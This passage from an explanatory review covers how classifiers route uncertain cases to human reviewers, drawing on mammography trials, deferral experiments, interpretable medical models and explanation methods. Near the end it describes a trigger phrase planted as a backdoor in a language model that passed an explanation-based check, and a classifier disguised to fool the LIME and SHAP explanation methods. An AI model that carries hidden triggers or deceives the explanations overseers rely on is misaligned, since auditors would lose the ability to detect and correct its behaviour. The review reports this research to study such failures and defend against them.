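|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Classifier alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Classifier, with uncertain cases going to the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The classifier was worse than the radiologist overall but still improved the result, because it was better than the radiologist on the examinations where it was confident. It correctly classified 63.0% of all examinations as normal. This is complementarity, at least on paper. The sensitivity figures don't account for cancers that both screening radiologists missed, though, because the data included only cancers that at least one of them had found. Vara, a company that sells screening software, funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

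In practice, Leibig and colleagues' software would prepare a normal report for the radiologist to confirm, and would warn a radiologist who was about to clear an examination it rated as suspicious. Their simulation assumes that the radiologist accepts every such report and warning, including the wrong ones. Real radiologists would do better than the simulation if they caught wrong reports, and worse if they dismissed correct warnings. For the examinations in the middle, which are referred to the radiologist, the simulation reuses the radiologist's original decision. Hiding the software's prediction makes this more plausible, since a wrong suggestion can sway radiologists reading mammograms. Cancer was also about as common among the referred examinations as in screening overall, so radiologists would not have to get used to a different mix.

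Both groups of researchers say that only prospective studies can show how clinicians would respond. Dvijotham and colleagues add that their results apply when the clinician and the classifier read each case independently, whereas in many clinics the clinician can see the classifier's output when deciding.

### Routing in working screening programmes

MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme, tested routing with radiologists during their normal work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women either to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software rated the risk of each mammogram and sent it to one or two radiologists. The ASCO Post reports that the software also highlighted suspicious findings on the scans.

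The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table uses the counts in Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

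| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers over two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers at screening, and earlier results from the trial showed that their reading workload fell by 44%. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18 (HealthDay, 2026), so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of nearly a fifth. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening is no worse than double reading by this measure, and the results support that claim. They do not establish that interval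 cancers fell, although several news reports said they did.

Finding more cancers at screening is also an imperfect measure of success. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that double reading would have found at the next round, and treating those earlier might still help. Others might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish between these possibilities.

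MASAI is good evidence that a score can be used to decide how much human attention each case gets. The software did not need to explain why it considered a mammogram risky, and radiologists did about half as much reading without any sign of worse results. But a radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group, so coverage, as defined earlier, was zero. The trial therefore did not test letting a classifier settle cases alone, as CoDoC and Leibig and colleagues' system would.

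The extra cancers are harder to attribute to routing. Sending some mammograms to one radiologist instead of two removes a chance to find a cancer, so it can't by itself increase the number found. The increase must have come mostly from something that changed how radiologists read the mammograms. The highlighting, a simple post hoc explanation, may have helped. Radiologists may also have looked harder when they knew the software had rated a mammogram as high-risk. The comparison group had neither, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. Separating the two effects would take a third group, in which the software routed the mammograms but put no marks on them.

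PRAIM, an observational study in the German screening programme, came closer to the design that Leibig and colleagues had simulated. It used Vara's software, which labelled examinations as normal when its confidence was high. If a radiologist was about to clear an examination that the software rated as highly suspicious, it showed a warning and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists using the software found more cancers than those working without it, and did not call back more women. But they chose whether to use it, so the two groups of examinations could have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments missed. PRAIM therefore gives weaker evidence about cause and effect than MASAI, though it covers many more women and shows how radiologists use such a system when it is optional. Like MASAI, it cannot isolate the effect of interpretability, because radiologists saw the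 marks and the warnings together.

It is also uncertain how far the Swedish result applies elsewhere. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports the researchers' caution that MASAI used one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and that most of its radiologists were experienced. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a much larger trial, set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

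### What people do with a deferred case

None of these screening studies measured how people decide the cases that a classifier leaves to them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that did, in which participants judged whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Around seven in ten such photographs are empty because wind or heat set off the camera, and the animals in the rest may be distant or camouflaged.

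The researchers first built a routing rule from old records, in which the classifier was right on 97.2% of the photographs and individual volunteers on 96.1%. The rule left about 1% of the photographs to people, those with scores in a middle range where volunteers had been more accurate than the classifier. The researchers estimated that this would cut the time people spent on photographs from 302 hours a month to at most 3.

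Bondi and colleagues then showed 80 of the deferred photographs to 198 people recruited online. Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions: with no message, with a message that the classifier had deferred, with the classifier's prediction, and with both. The researchers did not tell participants that the classifier had deferred on all 80. They picked the photographs so that the classifier was right on exactly half.

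| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% correct | about 56% correct |
| Participants told of the deferral | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

The two figures on the right follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Telling participants about the deferral made them significantly more accurate, statistically, and showing them the prediction made them significantly less so. Participants were most accurate when they were told about the deferral but not shown the prediction, scoring 3.5 points higher than when they were told nothing.

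Showing predictions lowered accuracy overall, even though half of them were right. Compared with participants who saw no message, those who saw only a prediction were 5.1 points more accurate on photographs that the classifier got right, but 8.7 points less accurate on photographs that it got wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute this to how often people already agreed with the classifier. Without any message, participants gave the same answer as the classifier on 69.6% of the photographs it got right and 44.9% of those it got wrong, so correct predictions had fewer answers left to change than wrong ones did. Showing predictions might do more good than harm if the classifier were right on most of its deferred cases.

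Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message about deferral may have helped because participants concluded the photographs were difficult and concentrated harder. They did not record how long people took, which might have tested this. They also doubt that the result will hold for other data, other ways of working or people with more expertise. When two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same survey, the message improved their accuracy too, but the other effects differed somewhat.

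The experiment also shows that review can add little accuracy. When participants could not see a prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the classifier got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. The classifier was right on 57.7% of all the deferred photographs. If participants had the same accuracy on each kind of photograph in that full set, they would be right on about 60% of it, so review would add only about two correct answers per hundred photographs. The photographs that confuse the classifier seem to confuse people too, although the volunteers in the old records might do better than people recruited online.

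Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a system that sends mammograms to two radiologists when the classifier is uncertain and otherwise decides alone. It reduced the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the number of women called back or cancers found. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, said that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations that the classifier was uncertain about. Each review would be more useful if a method could find images that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence but people find easy.

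### When the classifier withholds only some of its predictions

In the Serengeti task, a deferral leaves the person with no prediction. Medical classifiers often predict several conditions for one patient, so they could withhold some predictions and show others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of partial withholding with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

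The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous form of breathlessness. Its three common causes are pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of them. The researchers wrote up 45 real patients as short cases, each with test results and a chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the diagnosis.

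Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For these six, 125 clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions. The other 134 saw the same display, but a message saying the model "defers to you" replaced some of the scores. Before starting, this group had to confirm that a deferral meant the model might or might not have predicted the condition.

The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld all the wrong predictions and enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the withheld set. A real system could not do this because it would not have the true diagnoses, but it let the researchers study how clinicians respond to a deferral separately from the flaws of any particular routing rule. The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the system would withhold, so the classifier got nearly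 all of them wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55%* | 41% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the results without AI. Wrong predictions made clinicians less accurate and increased both missed and unnecessary treatments, as would be expected if they relied on the AI too much. The same group had found similar harm in an earlier experiment with deliberately biased models. Clinicians also missed more of the treatments that patients needed when predictions were withheld (42%) than when no AI was involved (31%).

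Two other conclusions have less support. Accuracy was seven points lower when the system withheld predictions than without AI, but this difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues also conclude that withholding wrong predictions partly undoes the harm of showing them. Accuracy was 55% when wrong predictions were withheld and 50% when they were shown, but the researchers report testing each result only against the one without AI. The five-point difference came entirely from fewer unnecessary treatments, as clinicians missed about as many treatments in both cases.

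Clinicians always handled the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have contributed to the change in their decisions when AI was introduced. Either would have affected both AI groups, so neither can explain the difference between those groups. The study was also an online survey, where wrong decisions couldn't harm patients. The table leaves out the conditions that the classifier got right, so it can't show whether clinicians would do better or worse overall with this system than without it.

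Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean that. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily and seemed more likely to be the cause. The experiment did not test either explanation. Under either explanation, a missing score affects the decision because other predictions are shown around it. This might be why the Serengeti participants, who saw one prediction or none, did not respond in the same way.

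Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the system deferred. If people concentrate more on difficult cases, as Bondi and colleagues suggest, that was not enough here to prevent an increase in missed treatments. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. Bondi and colleagues asked members of the public a single yes-or-no question, while the clinicians had to make three connected decisions about each patient.

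Experience with AI might help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision support tool in their own practice, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher when predictions were withheld than without AI. Among the others, it was 13 points higher. The researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. The experienced group also contained more physicians and more older clinicians, which might explain its results instead. If experience with AI does explain them, training could reduce the problem at little cost.

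A system could also tell clinicians why it deferred. If it said the X-ray was too blurred to judge for pneumonia, clinicians would be less likely to take the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have it. Pugnana and colleagues' concept bottleneck model gives reasons for deferring, but neither Bondi and colleagues nor Jabbour and colleagues tested messages with reasons. Interpretability might help here even if explanations of predictions turn out not to, because it would explain why the system made no prediction.

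Anyone who uses old records to choose a routing rule may underestimate how many treatments clinicians will miss. For the withheld conditions in this experiment, the records would have shown clinicians missing 31% of the treatments that patients needed. With the system in use, they missed 42%, which is 11 more untreated patients for every 100 who needed treatment. A real routing rule would do worse than the researchers' rule because it would show clinicians the confident errors and withhold more correct predictions that might have helped.

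The size of the change can decide whether a system is acceptable. An uncertain estimate from Jabbour and colleagues suggests that telling clinicians about a deferral might lower their accuracy by seven points. A drop that size would reduce the 90% reviewer accuracy that Chatrath and colleagues assumed to 83%. Claude Sonnet 5 would still meet its reliability target with such reviewers, but MiniMax M3 would not, because it needs them to be right at least 85.1% of the time.

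## Can looking inside a classifier reveal failures that its confidence hides?

The routing rules tested so far with real reviewers depend on a score, so they miss confident errors. Inspecting the classifier might catch some of these errors. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

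The researchers trained several kinds of model on past patients, and neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but they told the researchers that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic pneumonia patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics probably noticed breathing trouble and sought help sooner. A model that had learned this pattern might recommend sending asthmatics home, without the treatment that had kept them alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural networks.

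### Reading a model term by term

Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a generalized additive model on one of the same datasets. This kind of model gives a patient points for each feature and adds them up:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Each f is a curve learned from the data, so the points for age can stay flat until 50 and then climb. Ten more terms each depend on a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The prediction depends only on these terms, and a doctor can view each one as a graph or a heat map.

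The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient's other terms cancel out, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk. If asthma subtracted 0.4 (an invented figure), the total would fall to −1.25 and the predicted risk to 22%.

The asthma graph sloped downward, matching the old rule. The full model had 56 terms, and on 4,352 patients kept out of training its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Caruana says it was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. Unlike the readable kidney model, which lost almost three points of accuracy, this one seems to have lost no accuracy by being readable.

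Accuracy on held-out patients could not have exposed the asthma problem, because those patients came from the same records and the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die with that care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% for asthmatics is perfectly calibrated for those in the test set, and raising its prediction to 20% would make its test results worse. The prediction is correct for asthmatics who received intensive care, but it is a mistake to use it to decide who needs that care. A confidence score learned from those records can't flag the mistake, because the records don't show how asthmatics would fare without intensive care.

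Caruana points out that the same term, which treats asthmatics as low-risk, would be right for an insurer estimating future costs, since these patients will presumably keep getting good care.

### Turning a suspect term into a routing rule

A developer who finds such a term can delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. Caruana advises against removing the asthma column from the data, although the 2015 paper lists this as a possible repair for a neural network. He does not explain why, but a model without the column could probably learn much of the same pattern from related features, such as wheezing.

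The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The rule-learning system had missed these patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care, but they want further investigation before anyone edits the model's terms for these conditions. The patterns support the decision in the 1990s not to use the neural network on patients, because the researchers could have fixed its asthma problem but had no way to know what else needed fixing.

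Neither paper turns these findings into a routing rule, but doing so would be easy. For example, a doctor could decide every case where the model predicts low risk for a patient with asthma, chest pain, chronic lung disease or heart disease. Routing by confidence would leave many of these cases to the model, because it can predict low risk with high confidence. The operator can count in past records how many cases the rule would have sent for review, and the doctor would know what to check in each one.

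Routing asthmatics to a doctor also avoids a problem with redrawing the graph. If hospitals treated nearly all asthmatics aggressively, the records can't show how much asthma raises the risk for someone at home, so whoever redraws the graph has to guess. A doctor can judge each patient without an exact figure for that added risk.

But a group that is easy to describe may contain few errors. Suppose the model rates 500 asthmatics as low-risk and 60 of them need a hospital bed. A reviewer who checks the whole group will catch at most 12 errors per hundred cases. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the thousand with the lowest confidence contained 30 errors per hundred. To justify reviewing the asthmatics first, the operator would need to narrow the group or show that wrongly sending these patients home is much more harmful than the model's other mistakes.

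The graphs can also reveal gaps in the data. For 91% of the patients, the recorded heart rate was zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No recorded rates fell between 40 and 120. If another hospital entered a true rate of 80, the model would be using a part of the curve that no data supports. A developer who sees this can recode the values or send those patients to a doctor before the model makes a mistake.

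This evidence is a case history. Caruana and colleagues did not measure how often experts who read such graphs find real problems, or how often they suspect terms that are fine. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge, and an equally harmful but plausible pattern might have gone unnoticed. Reading every term also becomes impractical in large models. The same paper describes a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms, for which the researchers examined only the top six terms for each of three patients.

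The researchers also never confirmed that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule, but inferred it from the simpler system. Lee and colleagues describe a case where a similar inference would have been risky. In some datasets for testing whether one sentence follows from another, a model can find the answer from one of the two sentences alone. Later research found that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily use that shortcut.

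### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Images don't come with labelled features, such as whether a patient has asthma, that people can inspect. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that classifiers trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks could also recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, which helps to predict pneumonia when it is much more common at one hospital than another. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues found a similar drop in performance for classifiers that detected Covid-19. The explanation methods they used highlighted features outside the lungs, such as text markers on the image.

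Testing at other hospitals showed that the classifier was less accurate there, and this test didn't require explanations. The explanations suggested a cause, which could help a developer repair the classifier. They could also help a developer who has no labelled X-rays from other hospitals notice the problem, but only if the developer can recognise it from the explanations.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal that a model relies on an artefact in its training data. They planted artefacts in training images to produce models that verifiably relied on them. They then tried explanations that highlight the important parts of an input, measure the influence of a named concept, or rank the training examples behind a prediction. None of the three kinds worked well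 when the user did not already know what the artefact was, especially when it was hard to see, like a blurred background. The highlighting methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

These results leave post hoc explanations a narrow role. A developer who already suspects that a classifier relies on blurred backgrounds can blur some images and see whether the predictions change, without any explanation. Developers need the most help when they don't suspect a problem, but these methods did badly in that case. The additive model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* is different because its asthma term is visible even to someone who isn't looking for it.

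The finding is not settled for every explanation method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare these methods on unknown artefacts and argues that some may be effective.

### Confidence based on features that people can name

Some researchers have tried to give image classifiers something like readable terms and to use those terms for routing. In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) developed ORCA. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, which can measure how well a phrase fits an image.

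1. For each category, ORCA needs a list of K visual features, or concepts. A camel might have "humps on back" and "shaggy coat". A language model can write these lists.
2. CLIP scores the image against every concept of every category.
3. ORCA sorts the scores and keeps the K highest.
4. The category with the most concepts among those K becomes the prediction, and its share of them becomes the confidence score.

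If K is 10, and eight of the top concepts are for camels and two are for horses, ORCA predicts a camel with a confidence of 0.8. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier mistakes a ship near a road for a car, and an ordinary confidence score is high. ORCA's top concepts are split between cars ("four wheels") and trucks ("trailer"), so its confidence is much lower. A reviewer who sees the list can also guess that the road caused the mistake. A second version, ORCA-R, gives more weight to concepts near the top of the ranking.

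Nguyen and colleagues compared these scores with the maximum softmax probability on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The results below are for ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP. The last column uses the threshold at which each method accepts 95% of correct predictions.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names, softmax score | 58.4% | 0.794 | 72.9% |
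| Average over each category's concepts, softmax score | 63.2% | 0.808 | 71.3% |
| ORCA, counting concepts | 63.0% | 0.808 | 69.2% |
| ORCA-R, weighting concepts by rank | 63.2% | 0.809 | 71.7% |

The methods make different numbers of mistakes, so the last column does not compare them on the same errors. On 10,000 photographs, the first method would make 4,163 mistakes and accept about 3,035 of them. The counting version of ORCA would make 3,698 and accept about 2,559. Of the difference of about 476 accepted mistakes, about 339 come from making fewer mistakes and only about 137 from detecting them better. Averaging the same concepts is a fairer comparison for testing ORCA's ranking idea, and the counting version accepts about 67 fewer mistakes than averaging does.

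ORCA would still be a poor filter for serious decisions at this threshold. It would accept predictions for about 8,550 of the 10,000 photographs, and 30% of those predictions would be wrong. Because K is 25 here, its confidence can also take only 25 values above zero, so many photographs will tie. Which version of ORCA works better depends on the data. On one set of satellite images, ORCA-R accepted 76.5% of the wrong predictions, compared with 80.4% for the plain score and 86.3% for the counting version.

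Named concepts improve routing somewhat in these tests. The experiments did not measure whether the list of concepts helps a reviewer correct the error.

### Detecting failed cancer outlines from internal features

ORCA's concepts come from a list that people or a language model wrote. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, looked instead for features that a medical model had learned by itself. The model outlines tumours by labelling each part of a scan as tumour or not, a task called segmentation. A segmentation fails if its overlap with the correct outline is below a chosen level.

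Ma and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of the model, splitting each layer's activity into 1,536 features. When a feature overlapped closely enough with a structure marked on the scans, they named it after that structure, and two radiologists agreed with all the names they were shown. Failed segmentations activated fewer features, and activated them more weakly. In one example, a tumour feature was strongly active in a good segmentation and barely active in a failed one. The researchers then trained a second classifier to predict failure from all the features together.

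This detector was trained on prostate scans from three Dutch medical centres and tested, unchanged, on 158 scans from another dataset, where it had an AUROC of 0.736. The confidence scores and related measures calculated from the model's output had AUROCs between 0.480 and 0.531, about as good as guessing. This is a large difference for a hospital that buys a finished model, especially since it appeared under distribution shift.

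The detector learned from segmentations labelled as good or failed, while the output measures had no such training, so the comparison does not show that readable features caused the gain. A fairer test would use equally capable detectors trained on the output and on the raw internal activity. CANARY improved image routing with distances that nobody could interpret, so raw activity might do as well as named features. Ma and colleagues report that people cannot interpret some of the features that best predict failure, so the detector can pick a scan for review without giving the radiologist a usable reason.

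Using a detector that is easier to read also cost some performance. Logistic regression, which gives every feature a single weight, had an F1 score of 59.2 on the main prostate data, compared with 63.5 for a large set of decision trees. (F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.)

### A proof about predictions, and its limits

These experiments do not rule out that a better confidence score would catch the same errors. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) claim to prove that there are some failures that no confidence score can catch.

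The proof compares two models that are identical except for the weight they give one input feature, v. The first gives it a weight of 0, and the second gives it a large weight, such as 8. In all the data used to approve the models, v is 0, so it adds nothing to either model's output, and both produce exactly the same output for every case. They have the same accuracy, calibration and confidence scores, so no test that uses only those cases, their labels and the models' outputs can tell them apart better than chance. Once the models are in use, v is 1 in some cases. The second model then adds 8 to the log-odds, which is enough to reverse most predictions. In a demonstration with artificial data, the first model was right 82% of the time after this change and the second 41%. Somebody who could read the weights would have seen the difference before the models were used.

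The proof is correct, but it covers only what an operator can learn before the shift, so it doesn't show that monitoring predictions can't work. Shakhovska and colleagues say that it doesn't apply to a monitor that examines new cases during use. In their example, an alarm that goes off the first time v is not 0 would be enough, and it wouldn't need access to the weights.

Reading the weights is also less decisive than the proof suggests. The explanation test measures how far a model's pattern of weights has moved from a trusted reference, so the operator needs such a reference. The test would also count a large weight as a departure even if the feature never becomes active or the weight is justified.

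The proof can't show how often such failures arise, because it needs only one pair of models. Shakhovska and colleagues say they do not claim that deployed models typically contain a dormant feature like v. They argue that such a feature is similar to a sensor that activates only under stress and to a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in the training data. A second proof extends the result to features that are almost inactive. Neither proof fits the asthma problem, because asthma was present throughout the test data and the problem came from how hospitals had treated it.

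The experiments with planted triggers give mixed support for inspecting models. In one, a linear classifier predicted which Telegram messages people would forward most, and a simulated attacker added a rare cue to some of the training messages. As the attacker poisoned more messages, the share of new ones that the cue could push into the "heavily forwarded" category rose from 28% to 88%. Accuracy on matching validation data also rose, from 73% to 89%, because the cue made the task easier. The explanation test's measure of change rose from 0.10 to 0.18, but the researchers had set the limit at 0.20, so the compromised model would have passed. Without any attack, a shortage of training data raised the same measure to 0.33.

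In another experiment, the attacker planted a trigger phrase in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the phrase appeared in 20% of one category's training examples, the attack worked 99% of the time. The explanation test missed it because the researchers calculated the explanations on ordinary messages that did not contain the phrase. Anyone can read a feature's weight directly in a linear model, even if ordinary inputs don't activate the feature, but explanations of a neural network's response to ordinary inputs may never reveal it. The developer then has to know what to look for, as in the situation that Adebayo and colleagues studied.

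### Judging an interpretation by what it predicts

An explanation of why a model failed can sound convincing without helping anyone find the next failure. Lee and colleagues therefore want interpretations to predict what should happen under new conditions, so that a test can prove them wrong.

One example is a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron in the model becomes active whenever the Spanish translation needs a masculine word. It might detect doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would be harmless. Both explanations fit all the training data, but they predict different behavior on a sentence in which the doctor is a woman, so only a sentence like that can show whether the model needs fixing.

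By this standard, the detector for failed cancer outlines has some support, because Ma and colleagues finalized it on one dataset and it still worked on another. ORCA's explanation of the ship near the road has not been tested this way. If it is right, ships near roads should fool the classifier more often than ships at sea, which someone could check with new photographs.

An operator can run the same kind of check before building a routing rule on an interpretation. Suppose the interpretation marks 400 cases as suspect. The operator matches each with an unmarked case that has the same confidence score, then looks up the true answers for both groups. If 60 of the marked cases are wrong and 20 of the unmarked ones are, the interpretation identifies errors that the score misses. If both groups contain about 20 errors, the interpretation may still be true, but it isn't useful for routing.

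The asthma finding would fail this check on the original records, because the low-risk predictions were correct there. Testing it would require records from hospitals that treated some asthmatics less aggressively. If the doctors were right about the cause, those patients should have died more often than the model predicted.

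## Can the explanation itself be wrong?

The graphs in the additive pneumonia model were the model's own calculation, so doctors could rely on them to show how it made predictions. A reviewer working with an opaque classifier usually gets a post hoc explanation instead, and the method that produces it can introduce its own errors. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction.

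An explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong, and reviewers need such explanations. If a classifier reports pneumonia because of a text marker in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful explanation highlights the marker, and the reviewer can reject the prediction. An unfaithful explanation might highlight a shadow on the lung instead, making the error harder to catch.

An explanation can also look sensible without reflecting how the model made its prediction. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) used several methods to explain a language model's predictions about Indian court appeals, then compared the passages each method highlighted with those law students had marked as important. SHAP had an AUROC of 0.74 and LIME 0.62, compared with 0.47 for random highlighting. The researchers caution that these scores measure only agreement with the students. The model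 could have relied on passages that no lawyer would consider.

### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

LIME and SHAP are the most common methods for explaining single predictions. Both give every input feature a number, called an attribution, and neither needs access to the model's internals. LIME works in four steps.

1. It makes many altered copies of the case by adding random noise to the features.
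2. It runs the classifier on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original case.
4. It fits a linear model g to the classifier's outputs f, choosing the g that minimises the sum of weight × (f − g)² over all copies, plus a penalty for each feature that g uses.

The coefficients of g are the attributions.

SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose a fraud classifier gives payments an average score of 10% but scores one large payment from a new device at 80%. SHAP measures what each feature contributes by replacing the others with values from ordinary payments. The score is 30% when only the large amount is kept and 20% when only the new device is kept. Adding the amount first raises the score by 20 points (from 10% to 30%), and adding it second raises it by 60 (from 20% to 80%), so its attribution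 is the average, 40 points. The device adds 10 points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second, so its attribution is 30 points. The two attributions add up to 70 points, the difference between this payment's score and the average.

Even this correct attribution doesn't show how much of the score comes from the two features in combination. The amount alone adds 20 points and the device alone adds 10, so the other 40 come from the combination. With more features there are too many combinations to try, so SHAP estimates the attributions from a sample of them. By default, SHAP runs the classifier 500 times for each explanation, and LIME runs it 5,000 times.

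A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a prediction. The simplest kind calculates a gradient for each pixel, which is how much the predicted category's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network instead, so it marks broad regions. Guided Backpropagation works backward from the output, setting negative values to zero as it passes through the layers. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one.

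### Maps that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and redrew the saliency maps at each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change.

Gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, did not. Integrated gradients maps changed only partly. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the prediction had gone.

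In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had recognised it. The researchers also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and the two looked strikingly similar. A person who sees the outline of the right object can easily assume the network used it.

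*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) repeated the weight test on images of pneumonia and collapsed lungs, and this time Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM passed. The pass mark may explain the difference, because a method passed if randomising the weights changed its maps more than switching to another image typically did. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites a 2021 finding by Yona and Greenfeld that the test's result depends on the data, so the test alone can't settle which method is better.

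Newer methods tend to pass the randomisation test. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), the quality of the maps dropped considerably when the researchers randomised the network, though a fully random network still did slightly better than noise, so its architecture shaped the maps a little. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomisation greatly changed the maps of a model designed to be readable patch by patch. So only some methods have the original fault, and a developer can check for it before deployment. But passing shows only that a map depends on the model, and the map could still mark the wrong region.

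### Attributions that hide what the model uses

LIME and SHAP have a different weakness, which is that many of the altered copies they create are unlike any real case, and a classifier can treat them differently. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this with a classifier that rated defendants as high-risk purely because they were African American. They added a detector trained to recognise altered copies, so that the classifier still gave real defendants the racist prediction but used an invented feature unrelated to race for the altered copies.

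For one defendant, LIME originally gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature zero. After the classifier was disguised, LIME gave race zero and an invented feature 0.42. LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set. SHAP was harder to fool. The attack moved race out of first place for 84% of defendants, and the disguised classifier matched the original on 91% of real cases, compared with 100% for the version built to fool LIME.

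*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on the same data and got nearly identical results. Rawal and colleagues ran ten experiments with hidden discrimination by race or gender. With one exception, LIME and SHAP ranked the hidden feature first in at most 5% of explanations.

Both groups propose a remedy. Chauhan and colleagues multiply the LIME and SHAP attributions together. This held up better, but they acknowledge that they didn't design an attack against the combination. Rawal and colleagues' method learns from predictions the classifier has already made on real cases, and estimates how much each feature value helps to predict its output. It ranked the hidden feature first in more than 89% of explanations in every experiment. This attack can't affect the method because it never uses altered copies, but the experiments don't show whether a different attack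 could.

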